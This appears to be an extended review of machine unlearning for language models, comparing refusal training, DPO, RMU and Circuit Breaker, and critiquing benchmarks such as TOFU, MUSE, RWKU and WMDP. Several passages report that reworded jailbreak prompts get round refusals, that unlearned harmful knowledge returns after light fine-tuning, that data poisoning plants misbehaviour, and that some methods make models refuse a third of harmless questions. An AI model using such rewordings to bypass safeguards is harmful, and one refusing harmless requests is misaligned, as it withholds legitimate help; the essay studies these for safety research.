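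Yao and colleagues added a second loss, which pairs harmful prompts with randomly mismatched replies, to make forgetting easier. They also trained on normal prompts to protect ordinary performance. They report better alignment than RLHF in 2% of the computing time. However, a blank reply counts as a success under their goal, so the comparison does not show that people would prefer to use the unlearned model.

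### Refusal training and unlearning compared

According to *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), refusal training teaches a model to recognise harmful questions, which people can reword endlessly. The reworded questions tend to lead to the same few harmful answers, so unlearning those answers should be more efficient than training the model to refuse the questions.

They tested this on two open chatbots, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The training data consisted of 100 harmful questions, each with a refusal written by GPT-4o and a harmful answer written by an uncensored model, plus 1,000 ordinary conversations to preserve general ability. They tested each model on 100 other harmful questions, asked plainly and in five ways designed to get round refusals, none of which appeared in the training data.

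The study's own method, Safe Unlearning, minimises the sum of three losses with adjustable weights: a version of negative preference optimisation on the harmful answers, ordinary refusal training, and ordinary training on the conversations. The study also included two methods that do not train on refusals. RMU comes from *The WMDP Benchmark*, and Circuit Breaker trains the model until its internal representation of a harmful answer no longer resembles the original one.

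The table gives the results for Llama. The rate of harmful answers is the unweighted average of the six rates that Zhang, Yang and colleagues report. Perplexity measures how unlikely a set of harmful answers is under the model. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent, on average, to a choice between two equally likely tokens at each step. The last column shows how often the model refused harmless questions that sound dangerous.

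| Training | Harmful answers | Perplexity of harmful answers | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations only | 70.6% | 1.71 | 4.0% |
| Refusal training | 62.4% | 1.74 | 4.4% |
| DPO, large β | 26.7% | 2.2 | 8.8% |
| DPO, small β | 2.7% | 855,000 | 35.6% |
| RMU | 4.8% | 33,700 | 11.6% |
| Circuit Breaker | 3.0% | 1,760,000 | 5.2% |
| Safe Unlearning | 3.5% | 589,000 | 29.6% |

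Refusal training did poorly on Mistral, where it reduced the average from 81% to 62%, while Safe Unlearning reduced it to 6%. Both models scored about as well as before on a test of general knowledge. The starting rates may be a little high, because fine-tuning on harmless conversations can weaken a chatbot's existing safety training, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues point out. The refusal training also used only a hundred refusals, far fewer than a commercial developer would use.

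Refusal training raised perplexity from 1.71 to 1.74, which helps explain the failure. For an answer of 200 tokens, that increase would make the whole answer about 30 times less likely, and a lower probability for its first word or two could account for the entire drop. Refusal training probably left the likelihood of the rest of the answer unchanged.

Safe Unlearning includes refusal training, so its result alone cannot separate the effect of unlearning from that of refusal training. RMU and Circuit Breaker are better evidence that acting on the harmful answers is what matters, since they did about as well without any refusals.

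Zhang, Yang and colleagues call a method unlearning-based if it substantially reduces the probability of harmful responses. By this test, DPO counts as unlearning when β is small but not when it is large, even with the same algorithm and data. This is because a large β lets training stop once the refusal is well ahead of the harmful response, even if the harmful response has not become much less likely.

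Perplexity on harmful answers is a useful test, but it doesn't establish that the model has lost any knowledge. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that guessed every token at random would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Three of the models in the table had a higher perplexity than that on the harmful answers. A model retrained without any harmful text would still do better than random guessing, since it would often predict "the" after "of". These three models had learned to avoid a certain kind of text, which is also how Ren and colleagues explained the behaviour of a model that had unlearned invented authors. Yao and colleagues' model still gave harmful replies at a far higher loss, so a very high perplexity on one set of harmful answers does not rule out other harmful answers.

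Zhang, Yang and colleagues focus on how well the effect spread. A model that unlearned answers about theft also stopped giving answers about bombs, which is welcome for safety but would count as damage under data deletion. They call this a ripple effect and attribute it partly to steps that harmful activities share and partly to stock phrases that begin harmful answers. Forgetting how to steal would be unlikely to remove knowledge of chemistry, so the stock phrases and general character of harmful answers may explain more of the effect than the shared steps do. Their definition of harmful knowledge is broad enough to include a racist joke. The methods did worst on open-ended requests, such as one for a post arguing that disabled people are a burden on the economy, which a model can write without special knowledge.

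### When preference training did better

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled whether unlearning or safety fine-tuning protects better. In its abstract, *SafeLLM* (2025) claims that its method, which traces harmful output to particular parts of the network, makes models safer than supervised fine-tuning or DPO does. The abstract describes the aim as unlearning harmful knowledge and the last stage as suppressing unsafe behaviour.

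DPO came out ahead of conventional unlearning in an experiment by Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*. They fine-tuned four small open models on medical questions and answers and added a different form of protection to each copy. One copy had DPO on 40,000 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Another had gradient ascent on 40,000 harmful examples from the same collection. They tested the copies on harmful questions asked plainly and then on reworded ones designed to get round refusals. With plain questions, gradient ascent allowed no harmful answers at all and DPO allowed at most 2.8%. The reworded questions gave a different order:

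| Model | Medical data only | With DPO | With gradient ascent | With Exclusive Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48.6% | 6.7% | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.3% | 3.5% | 25.5% | 0.1% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 39.2% | 20.8% | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 45.9% | 28.6% | 42.1% | 0.3% |

These are rates of harmful answers on one of two sets of reworded questions, and results on the other set were similar. Sasaki and colleagues found that rewording a harmful question brought its internal representation in the model closer to those of ordinary questions, on which the unlearning had no effect. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) reports a similar result for unlearning, DPO and supervised safety fine-tuning. The more effectively a harmful request was disguised, the more the change in the weights affected it as it would a safe one.

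The two comparisons conflict less than they appear to. Sasaki and colleagues did not test plain refusal training, which failed badly in the earlier study by Zhang, Yang and colleagues. That earlier study also found that DPO with a small β was as good as any form of unlearning. The protection depended much more on the details of the method than on whether researchers called it unlearning or alignment.

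The last column covers the method that Sasaki and colleagues propose. They specify what the model should keep, in this case medicine, and train it to forget everything else. The model generates text, and training pushes its predictions on that text towards giving every possible next token the same probability. The model also trains normally on the medical data. If its predictions for a prompt are nearly uniform, the system returns the fixed sentence "I can't answer the instruction," so the user sees a refusal even though the model was not trained to refuse.

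The side effects are large and intended. The largest of the four models went from solving 71% of a set of school mathematics problems to solving less than 1%. But after further fine-tuning on 400 ordinary examples, the rate of harmful answers rose to about 40%. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that the method suppresses harmful capabilities without fully erasing them.

A model trained from random weights on the retained data alone, which is the retrained reference taken literally, could not produce basic language and scored nearly zero. Data deletion would require the unlearned model to behave like this one, which would make it useless to a hospital.

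### Refusals under each standard

Refusal training can meet the standard of data deletion, but mostly by luck. Suppose a woman asks a company to delete an article that gives her home town. A model retrained without the article may say it doesn't know where she lives, particularly if its developer has trained it to admit ignorance. A model trained to say "I don't know" about her would then match it on that question, but not if the retrained model would have guessed a town. The two models also have to match on other tests, such as continuing the article when given half of it. As Xu and colleagues warn, refusal alone does not establish removal.

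The wording of a refusal matters somewhat, because "I don't know" imitates a model that never saw the material, while "I can't help with that" states a policy. A chatbot retrained without the deleted data might still refuse to discuss pathogens because the remaining data taught it that policy, so its refusal would not show what it knew.

The deletion standard often doesn't apply to harmful answers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues used answers that came from another model, so deletion would require no change to the model being defended, and every successful defence would fail the standard because it changes the model.

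Capability removal is a harder standard for refusal training to meet, since the Llama model trained to refuse still gave harmful answers to 62% of the test requests. Methods that act on the answers came much closer to meeting it. But if a method is disqualified when the knowledge returns, then Exclusive Unlearning also fails, because the knowledge returns after 400 examples. Shankar and colleagues found no method that reliably achieves true forgetting. Excluding refusal training because the knowledge remains in the weights would therefore mean excluding most published unlearning too.

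Refusal training was made to meet the standard of suppression, and how well it does so can be measured. On new harmful questions asked plainly, it reduced harmful answers from 67% to 34% in Mistral and from 25% to 17% in Llama, while DPO reduced them to zero in both. With a small β, DPO also made Llama refuse more than a third of harmless questions that sounded dangerous. Whether that is acceptable depends on who uses the model, and Liu and colleagues warn that frequent refusals outside the scope of unlearning would make a model unpleasant to use.

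### Why not all safety fine-tuning

Much safety fine-tuning only adds behaviors, such as explaining a refusal, mentioning a helpline to someone in distress, or saying how sure the chatbot is of an answer. Qiu and colleagues' division into positive and negative alignment sensibly leaves these out of unlearning. The division is harder to apply to a single training run. Each pair in a preference dataset contains an answer to encourage and one to discourage, and DPO acts on both at once, so the same step would be partly alignment and partly unlearning.

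A named target distinguishes unlearning from safety training more clearly. In the surveys, the model should refuse questions about designated material, such as an invented author or a list of facts, and answer everything else as before. RLHF usually starts from general preferences about answers, with no list of things to forget. This criterion excludes most RLHF, but not training a model to refuse questions about pathogens, which targets a specific subject with defined limits.

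Surveys also have a practical reason to exclude safety fine-tuning. If all of it counted as unlearning, almost every commercial chatbot would be an unlearned model, and a survey of unlearning would have to cover the whole literature on alignment. Qiu and colleagues write that detailed discussion of the related topics is beyond the scope of their survey.

In practice, whether a method counts as unlearning often seems to depend on what researchers call it. Lu and colleagues described Quark as unlearning, and three of the four surveys include it. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* instead treats unlearning as one of three kinds of safety fine-tuning. Yoon and colleagues accept only the retrained model as a baseline, which would exclude refusal training.

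Qiu and colleagues also use "unlearning" for the opposite case, the removal of a model's safety alignment, which they treat as an attack. If the word covers both training a model to refuse and removing its tendency to refuse, readers can't tell from it what the model has lost.

| Survey | Refusals | Reinforcement learning | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | One permitted response after unlearning | Includes Quark | Unlearning is an alternative to RLHF |
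| Li, Geng and colleagues | Includes preference optimisation towards "I do not know" | A family of methods, with Quark as the pioneer | One area in which developers apply unlearning |
| Ren and colleagues | A method of suppression | No entry in the taxonomy | No entry in the taxonomy |
| Qiu and colleagues | One of several outcomes that researchers accept; RULE rewards them | Includes Quark, DeMem and RULE | A related topic, with unlearning as its negative half |

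## What benchmarks and experiments treat as the target

Someone writing a survey can leave open whether a refusal counts as unlearning, but someone building a benchmark has to choose the material to forget, write questions that test for it and decide which score counts as success. Yoon and colleagues name four leading benchmarks for language models: TOFU, MUSE, RWKU and WMDP. All four appeared between January and July 2024, and each has a different target.

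### Benchmarks with a retrained reference

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) starts from the case of a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants a language model to forget them. The researchers invented people so that they would know exactly what the model had read about each one. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. Their first, generic prompt produced authors who were far too similar. Most were born between 1970 and 1980, often in August, and their book titles repeated words like "whispers", "tides", "echoes" and "shadows". So the researchers fixed each author's birthplace, birth year and genre in advance, and took words for the titles from a list of real books.

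They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on questions and answers about all 200 authors. The forget set consists of the questions and answers about 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. The retrained reference is the same starting model fine-tuned only on the questions and answers about the others.

The test looks at which answers a model finds likely. For every question, GPT-4 also wrote a reworded right answer and five wrong answers in the same style. If the question is which genre the invented Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in, the right answer is historical fiction and a wrong one is romance. Then

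truth ratio = average probability of the wrong answers / probability of the reworded right answer

with an adjustment for length. A model that knows the author should have a ratio well below 1. Researchers calculate the ratio for each question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the reference. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two collections of ratios. For every possible value, it takes the share of each model's ratios that fall below that value, and it finds the point where the two shares differ most. The resulting p-value is forget quality, the score that Lizzo and Heck plotted, and a high value counts as success.

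With n questions and the usual threshold of 0.05, their formula for the test implies that

smallest detectable gap = 1.36 × √(2/n)

With the 40 questions about 2 authors, the test detects only gaps larger than 30 percentage points, while a gap of 10 points is enough with the 400 questions about 20 authors.

None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried passed, even with only 2 authors to forget. With 10 or 20, some runs reached a high forget quality, but by then the model was useless. One model, asked about an author's plans, began a sensible sentence and ended it with "running running running". Maini and colleagues point out that gibberish can raise the forget quality score, because a model that finds every answer equally unlikely may have the same truth ratios as one that never learned the facts. They therefore report forget quality together with model utility, which combines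 nine scores on other authors and general facts and falls close to zero if any one of them does.

One of the four methods trained the model on replies such as "I do not know the answer." Surveys disagree about whether this was DPO or plain refusal training. Liu and colleagues correctly describe it as refusal training, since Maini and colleagues tried DPO, found it unstable, and trained on the replies directly instead.

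Later methods did much better. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 out of 1 on the smallest forget set. On the larger sets, the method's answers overlapped with the true answers about as much as the retrained model's did, while other methods' answers overlapped much less because they were mostly nonsense. The method subtracts a helper model's scores from the original model's scores while it writes. The original weights do not change, so they presumably still hold everything about the authors. The method can still get a near-perfect result because TOFU tests only the probabilities of answers.

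*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) still describes TOFU as the field's de facto testbed. But Yoon and colleagues found several studies that didn't use it as designed. These studies left out the retrained reference model and counted it as success when the model failed to reproduce the answers. Used this way, the benchmark tests suppression instead of data deletion.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses larger texts that somebody might want removed. One forget set is 0.8 million tokens of BBC news articles from after August 2023. The other is the Harry Potter novels, whose size the paper gives as 1.1 million tokens in one table and 3.3 million in another. For the novels, the retain set is articles from a Harry Potter fan wiki. This matches the lawyer's reading of "forget Harry Potter", since the model should forget passages from the novels, such as what Aunt Petunia tells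 her son about the frying pan, but still know facts about their world, such as which spell opens things.

Lee and colleagues also built their reference by fine-tuning. They took models that had not seen the material and trained one copy on the forget and retain sets together and another on the retain set alone. For the novels, they needed a model that had not been pretrained on the Harry Potter books.

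MUSE has six criteria. The owner of the text wants the model not to recite it, not to answer questions about it, and not to reveal that it was ever in the training data. The company running the model wants it to stay useful, to cope with large forget sets, and to handle one request after another. To check for traces of training, researchers try to tell the forgotten texts apart from similar unseen texts by how familiar the model finds them. They express the result relative to the retrained reference, so that 0% means no more of a trace than the reference shows, and anything within 5% either way passes. These are some of the results on the news articles:

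| Model | Recitation | Questions about forgotten articles | Trace of training | Questions about other articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on the retain set | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4% | 0.0 |
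| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8% | 55.8 |

The other three columns measure word overlap with the true text or answer, so the reference scores 33.1 on articles it never saw. Lee and colleagues write that an unlearned model should behave like the retrained one on any measure. Yet they count lower scores as better for recitation and questions, and they praise methods that reach zero. On the questions about forgotten articles, gradient ascent scores 0.0 and task vectors score 66.2, both 33.1 points from the reference. Only task vectors, which barely changed the model, fail this part of the benchmark, even though gradient ascent destroyed the model.

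The trace of training is the criterion that comes closest to testing data deletion, because it measures the influence of the texts even when the model doesn't repeat them. It also detects methods that forget too much. After gradient ascent with training on the retain set, the forgotten articles stood out because the model assigned them abnormally low probability. Plain gradient ascent came closest to passing on the news articles, at 5.2%, but that model could no longer answer questions about anything.

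On the novels, Lee and colleagues tested a simplified version of Eldan and Russinovich's method that adjusts the model's predictions as it writes and leaves out the replacement names. Recitation fell from 99.8 to 18.0, close to the reference's 14.3, but the score on questions about the books fell only from 59.4 to 55.7, while the reference scored 28.9. This might satisfy a publisher worried about recitation, but not one who wanted the books out of the training data.

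Lee and colleagues also enlarged the news forget set in stages to 3.3 million tokens, and separately applied four requests of 0.8 million tokens one after another. Both made the models steadily less useful. The repeated requests matter because, as they read the GDPR, a company has 30 days to act on each one, so it can't save them all up for one large deletion.

### Benchmarks without one

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 real people as targets, taken from a ranking of famous people and ordered by the popularity of their Wikipedia pages. They wanted knowledge that many models already have from pretraining, so that nobody needs to teach it to them first. Maini and colleagues had deliberately avoided such people. They wrote that it is unclear what forgetting a former president could mean, since such people appear in so many documents, and that removing them matters less because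 they are public figures.

RWKU gives the researcher a model, a person's name and a short description of that person, but no forget set. Jin and colleagues argue that handing over private documents for unlearning could leak them a second time, and that nobody can find every training text about a famous person. For the latter reason, RWKU also has no reference model retrained without those texts. For unlearning methods that need texts, Jin and colleagues had the model write about the person and used its output as the forget set.

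The test consists of 13,131 probes, including questions, sentences with blanks to fill in, and attempts by a hostile user to get an answer. Jin and colleagues kept only the queries that Llama 3 8B could answer. Another 11,379 probes cover neighbouring facts that the model should keep. A model that has forgotten Stephen King should not be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. Jin and colleagues say that choosing people as targets makes the boundary between what to forget and what to keep clear, but they drew it using Wikipedia links, popularity figures and GPT-4, and someone else might well have drawn it elsewhere. The plot of the novel, for instance, could fall on either side.

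WMDP targets hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on its 4,157 multiple-choice questions. They sort knowledge into three levels. They want models to keep general science, such as the fact that ransomware is a type of malware. Above all, they want models to lose the most dangerous details, but the questions leave these out because publishing them would help attackers. The questions instead cover the level in between, which consists of precursors, neighbours and components of those details.

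The forget set is a less direct proxy for the target knowledge than the test questions are. Jin and colleagues describe it as scientific papers from PubMed for biology and documents from GitHub for cybersecurity, with Wikipedia text as the retain set. A developer therefore trains on papers and documents, tests with questions, and hopes that both are good proxies for knowledge found in neither. Li and colleagues report that models with lower scores were also less capable of malicious use, which supports using the questions as a proxy. They add that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

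A method succeeds if it lowers accuracy on the questions while preserving general ability. Li and colleagues report that their own method did this with little loss of general ability. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%. A score well below that would be suspicious, because a model has to recognise the right answers to avoid them so reliably. Lower accuracy is therefore better only up to a point, even when the target is a capability.

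Researchers still use WMDP. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that its method lowers accuracy more than RMU does in biology and cybersecurity on two small models, Phi-1.5 and Zephyr-7B. It describes the benchmark as a test of "suppressing hazardous content generation". But Li and colleagues wanted to remove the knowledge, and WMDP's multiple-choice questions do not require a model to generate hazardous content.

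### What perfect deletion would score

| Benchmark | Target | Forget set | Retrained reference | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 2, 10 or 20 invented authors | The questions and answers that taught the model about them | Yes | Truth ratios like the reference's, and a useful model |
| MUSE | News articles or the Harry Potter novels | The texts themselves | Yes | Little recitation, few answers, no more trace of training than the reference, and a useful model |
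| RWKU | A famous person | None; the researcher has to make one | No | Few answers about the person, with neighbouring facts kept |
| WMDP | Knowledge that helps build weapons | Published papers and documents on related subjects | No | Low accuracy on hazardous questions, with general ability kept |

If a developer could delete a forget set perfectly, leaving exactly a model trained without it, that model would have excellent forget quality on TOFU. Maini and colleagues checked this by comparing models they had fine-tuned on different selections of retained authors, and the p-values on forgotten authors were between 0.77 and 0.99.

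A model retrained without the texts to be forgotten would look worse than a ruined model on MUSE's questions about the forgotten news articles. On WMDP, it might score nearly as high as the original model, which would count as failure, because other texts cover much of the biology in the PubMed papers. RWKU supplies no texts to delete, so the developer would have to decide what to remove. If the developer removed only Stephen King's Wikipedia page, the model would still learn who wrote *The Shining* from thousands of reviews and interviews.

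WMDP was not designed to test data deletion, so it is not a flaw in the benchmark that a perfect deletion would fail it. But a good result on WMDP can't confirm a good result on TOFU.

### When an instruction is enough

Jin and colleagues included a method that leaves the model's weights alone. They simply instructed the model to behave as if it had forgotten the person. On Llama 3 it did better than any method that changed the weights:

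| Llama 3 8B | Blanks filled in | Questions answered | All probes about the person | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.9 | 76.4 | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| Instruction only | 26.2 | 1.9 | 12.8 | 55.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 41.9 | 79.0 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 33.4 | 21.0 | 26.2 | 72.6 |
| Refusal training | 72.7 | 13.4 | 33.1 | 67.4 |

Lower is better in the first three columns of scores and higher is better in the last. The instruction worked too broadly, and the model's score on neighbouring facts fell by more than a third. On Phi-3, a smaller model, the instruction reduced the overall score only from 51.8 to 36.0, while gradient ascent reduced it to 21.6. Jin and colleagues attribute this to how well each model follows instructions. So a model can score better on this benchmark because it follows instructions better, without having lost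 any knowledge.

This shows that output control alone can score well. It doesn't show whether the other methods in the table removed more than the instruction did. Jin and colleagues also tested whether the models still showed signs of having been trained on text about the person, and nearly every method trained on the self-written texts failed this test.

Maini and colleagues exclude such instructions from TOFU, calling them a form of prompt engineering that gives no real privacy under the right to be forgotten. Yoon and colleagues likewise class instructions with guardrails and output filters, which work outside the model. An instruction that ranks first on RWKU is therefore ineligible for TOFU. Both decisions are reasonable, since TOFU is modelled on a legal request for erasure and RWKU mostly tests what a model reveals.

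Refusal training produces a similar but smaller gap. After this training, Llama 3 answered few questions but could still fill in most of the blanks. It had learned to reply "I do not know the answer" to questions, but not to sentences with blanks. The experiments that Yoon and colleagues review show that knowledge a model has supposedly lost can often be recovered.

### Whether the exact texts matter

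Changing the texts in the forget set changes the request if the target is a set of training texts, but a subject could be represented equally well by many different texts. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this by deliberately damaging the forget set and checking whether unlearning still works.

They used WMDP and the open model Zephyr-7B, with two methods, RMU and negative preference optimisation. In one version, they masked a random share of the tokens in every document, from none up to 90%. In another, they asked the model to rewrite each document in its own words before unlearning it. In a third, the rewriting also added a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that lets software recognise the text later. They left the retain set unchanged and tested every model with the original questions.

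Up to about 30% masking hardly changed the results, but heavier masking made unlearning noticeably weaker. Unlearning lowered accuracy on hazardous questions by about the same amount, and left about the same general ability, whether the forget set was clean, 30% masked, rewritten or watermarked.

Wang and colleagues explain this by saying that the words that matter most for forgetting survive the damage. This is plausible for a long scientific paper, which repeats its technical terms so often that a random mask is unlikely to hide all of them. It also fits a target like WMDP's, where the forget set serves to indicate a subject, and slightly damaged text can still do that. The finding should help developers who have only fragments of the material or can't show the original to anyone.

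This result would be less reassuring for data deletion. If the forget set contained one letter with a private address, masking 30% of its tokens might hide the house number, which is the only part that has to be forgotten. And a method that has the same effect whether it is given the original document or a paraphrase isn't responding to anything specific to the original. Wang and colleagues didn't need that specificity on WMDP, where the documents represent a subject. Their design also can't show how broad the effect is. Repeating the experiment with harmless biology papers as the forget set would help, because an equal drop in accuracy would mean the methods were responding to biology in general.

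Jin and colleagues compared two forget sets about the same people, one of descriptions the model wrote itself and one of text from their Wikipedia pages. With gradient ascent on Phi-3, the self-written text reduced the score on the person from 51.8 to 21.6, while the Wikipedia text reduced it only to 42.2. On Llama 3, both reduced it to about 42, but the self-written text did less damage to neighbouring facts, on which the model scored 79.0, compared with 68.1 for the Wikipedia text. They suggest that Wikipedia pages contain a good deal of irrelevant material, while a model's own text is closer to what it remembers.

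Using the model's own description of a person as the forget set makes sense when the target is everything the model has learned about them. It makes much less sense when the person has asked for a particular article to be deleted, because the description mixes what the model learned from that article with what it learned elsewhere, and may also contain errors.

### One statement or a whole subject

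Requests also differ in size. Qiu and colleagues divide them into sample-level and entity-level requests. *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a similar pair, instance-level and domain-level forgetting. For a domain such as Harry Potter, the real forget set is every training text that belongs to the domain. For an instance such as "Ron is 16 years old", it is every training text that matches the statement exactly.

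They then define an ideal forget set for each case, which adds texts with the same meaning that are not in the corpus, such as paraphrases or statements that follow logically from the original. They want unlearning to cover this larger set, but still describe retraining without the real forget set as the most feasible gold standard.

The two standards can differ, and for single statements the definition misses some sentences that teach the same fact. Suppose the training corpus contains "Ron is 16 years old" and "Ron, now sixteen, went downstairs". The real forget set contains only the first, because only the first matches exactly. The ideal set adds only texts from outside the corpus, so, read literally, it omits the second sentence too. A model retrained without the real forget set would still learn Ron's age from that sentence. In practice, Xu and colleagues generate paraphrases without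 checking whether they are in the corpus, so their method can include such sentences and is more sensible than their definition.

The BiForget method has the target model write its own forget set. For a domain, the model first lists concepts and characters, then writes questions, answers and summaries about each of them. A second stage uses prompts meant to bring out material that ordinary prompts miss. The program measures how varied the texts are and stops when new ones add almost no variety. For a single statement, the model only rewords it in different styles, and the variety usually levels off after one round.

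Xu and colleagues report that their forget set for Harry Potter is about 20 points more relevant and about 0.05 more diverse than earlier ones, with half as much text. These scores are for the forget set, not the unlearned model. The relevance score is also hard to interpret because it is a distance on a t-SNE projection, which often distorts the distances between separate groups of points. They say that their sets also lead to more robust forgetting with less damage, which matters more than these scores.

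Xu and colleagues explain the weak forgetting of single facts by saying that fixed templates like TOFU's encourage methods to suppress the wording and leave the information in place. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' experiments on damaged documents, from which they conclude that methods respond to meaning and are barely affected by wording. The two explanations can probably both be right, because the studies used different targets. A collection of long papers on one subject gives a method many ways to detect the subject, while a single question and answer gives it little besides the wording.

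Despite the definitions, papers disagree about which level TOFU tests. Xu and colleagues treat it as a benchmark for instance-level forgetting and cite it as showing that most methods struggle with that. But Maini and colleagues, who created TOFU, write that all its settings are entity-level, because the model should forget everything about an author. They left instance-level forgetting, such as forgetting one answer about a person, for future work. They also set aside behaviour-level unlearning, which would include alignment, because alignment is a field of its own.

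Xu and colleagues also cite MUSE as an example of removing broad knowledge of the Harry Potter universe. In MUSE, though, Lee and colleagues want a model to forget the novels but keep the fan wiki's account of that universe. A forget set built from a list of the concepts and characters would cover much of what the wiki says. A model that forgot all of it would do very well by Xu and colleagues' definition but fail MUSE's test of what it knows about the spells.

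## The dispute over how widely to use the word

In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Yoon and colleagues argue that "machine unlearning" should mean only data deletion. They think researchers misunderstand each other because they use the term for several different aims. They want work with other aims to continue, but under other names and with its own tests. They complain that a reader who sees "unlearning" in a title can't tell whether the researchers claim to have matched a retrained model or only to have changed how a system replies to certain prompts.

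### Five other names

They sort the rest of the literature into five categories, which they admit overlap. In an appendix they write out a typical objective for each one and explain why a retrained model might behave differently:

| Category | What the method does | Example | How a retrained model might differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood suppression | Makes chosen text less probable | Gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation | It may still find similar text fairly probable |
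| Representation obfuscation | Makes the model's internal activity or predictions uninformative | RMU, Circuit Breaker | It may answer confidently from the remaining data |
| Knowledge editing | Teaches a replacement answer | Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter method | It need not give the replacement |
| Behavioural refusal | Teaches "I don't know" | The refusal training in TOFU | It may answer fully, partly or wrongly |
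| Inference-time intervention | Filters or steers a model whose weights stay the same | Instructing a model to act as if it had forgotten someone | It needs no filter, so nobody can switch one off |

Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation as methods intended to remove knowledge, whereas Yoon and colleagues class both as suppression. Both groups say they sort methods by intention. By that standard, Ren and colleagues have the better case for negative preference optimisation, because its designers wanted a model that behaved like the retrained one and compared the two on TOFU. Yoon and colleagues actually sort by the formula, whose loss is lowest when the forgotten text has a probability of zero. The practical disagreement is small, since Ren and colleagues also conclude that these methods mostly suppress knowledge.

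Neither sorting follows from Yoon and colleagues' definition, which depends only on the resulting model, not on how a developer produced it. Negative preference optimisation achieves approximate unlearning, by whichever measure the researchers chose, if it brings a model close to the reference on a small forget set, but not if it runs for so long that the model starts writing nonsense. Yoon and colleagues give more useful advice elsewhere in the paper, where they suggest looking at what guarantee a study claims and what baseline it uses.

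### A skill that outlasts the data

Their most interesting case concerns a skill that a model gained from data it should not have had. A company trains its model on step-by-step mathematical solutions produced by a competitor's model. The competitor, whose terms forbid this, later demands that the company make its model unlearn the solutions. By then the model has become better at mathematics in general. If the test for unlearning uses only the same problems, the company can pass by making the model refuse them, and the model keeps its general improvement.

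Yoon and colleagues call the general skill a derived capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model solves 60 of 100 unfamiliar problems before unlearning and would solve 42 if retrained without the solutions. The unlearned model should solve about 42. A score of 60 would suggest that the solutions still had an effect, and a score of 5 would mean that the model had also lost mathematics it had learned legitimately.

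Most surveys instead describe unlearning as forgetting one thing while staying good at everything else. The company would prefer to keep the skill, but Yoon and colleagues say that a method designed to preserve a capability that came from the forget set isn't unlearning. This follows from their definition. It also means that a company would lose much more through deletion than the word "forget" suggests, which explains why it might settle for a refusal.

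The case is hypothetical, and they report no experiment on it. They do cite an experimental study of a similar problem, data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples that teach a model to misbehave. The study's forget set contained only poisoned examples, and existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the bad behaviour. Poisoning is an easier case to argue from because nobody wants to keep what the poisoned data taught.

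### Who chooses the forget set

According to Yoon and colleagues, the targets of the other five categories depend on policy, whereas in deletion the forget set fixes the target. If a model must not help with bombs, somebody has to decide whether that covers only instructions for building one or a good deal of chemistry too. If it must forget that Paris is the capital of France, somebody has to decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital.

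But somebody also has to choose the forget set. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), by a large group of computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers, describes the choice as "difficult, if not arbitrary". If a woman asks a company to remove pictures of her from the data behind an image generator, the company could delete only the photographs that show her alone, or also family photographs, or also those that show her walking past in the background. If the request is to remove Spiderman, the company could delete the copyrighted drawings it can find and leave people in Halloween costumes. It could also delete everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue, but that would remove far more than requested.

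So choosing a forget set is a policy decision, and Yoon and colleagues understate this when they describe the forget set as objective. They concede that subjectivity can make a precise forget set hard to specify, but say this is not the core issue. Their definition also leaves open how to measure the distance from the reference and how much distance to tolerate.

Even so, the contrast is useful. Once the company has a list of photographs, two engineers who disagree about whether the list is fair can still agree on whether the model behaves as if it had never seen the photographs. With a request to forget Stephen King, they have to reconsider the scope for each test question, such as whether the model may discuss a film adaptation.

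Bogen and colleagues separate three kinds of target. Observed information is whatever the training data contain, such as a sentence giving Susan's phone number. Latent information is what a model can derive from those data. If one text says that Susan lives in Philadelphia and another says that Carlos is going to her house on Thursday, the model can work out where Carlos will be. Higher-order concepts are larger combinations of information, such as Spiderman, toxicity or mathematical reasoning. Bogen and colleagues admit that the line between latent information and higher-order concepts is somewhat arbitrary. Removal methods act directly only on observed information.

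Their best evidence is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It is effectively a reference model retrained without unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw something very like him, because the licensed pictures include people's own photographs, for instance from Disney World. A model can therefore retain a concept even when all the data targeted for deletion has been removed.

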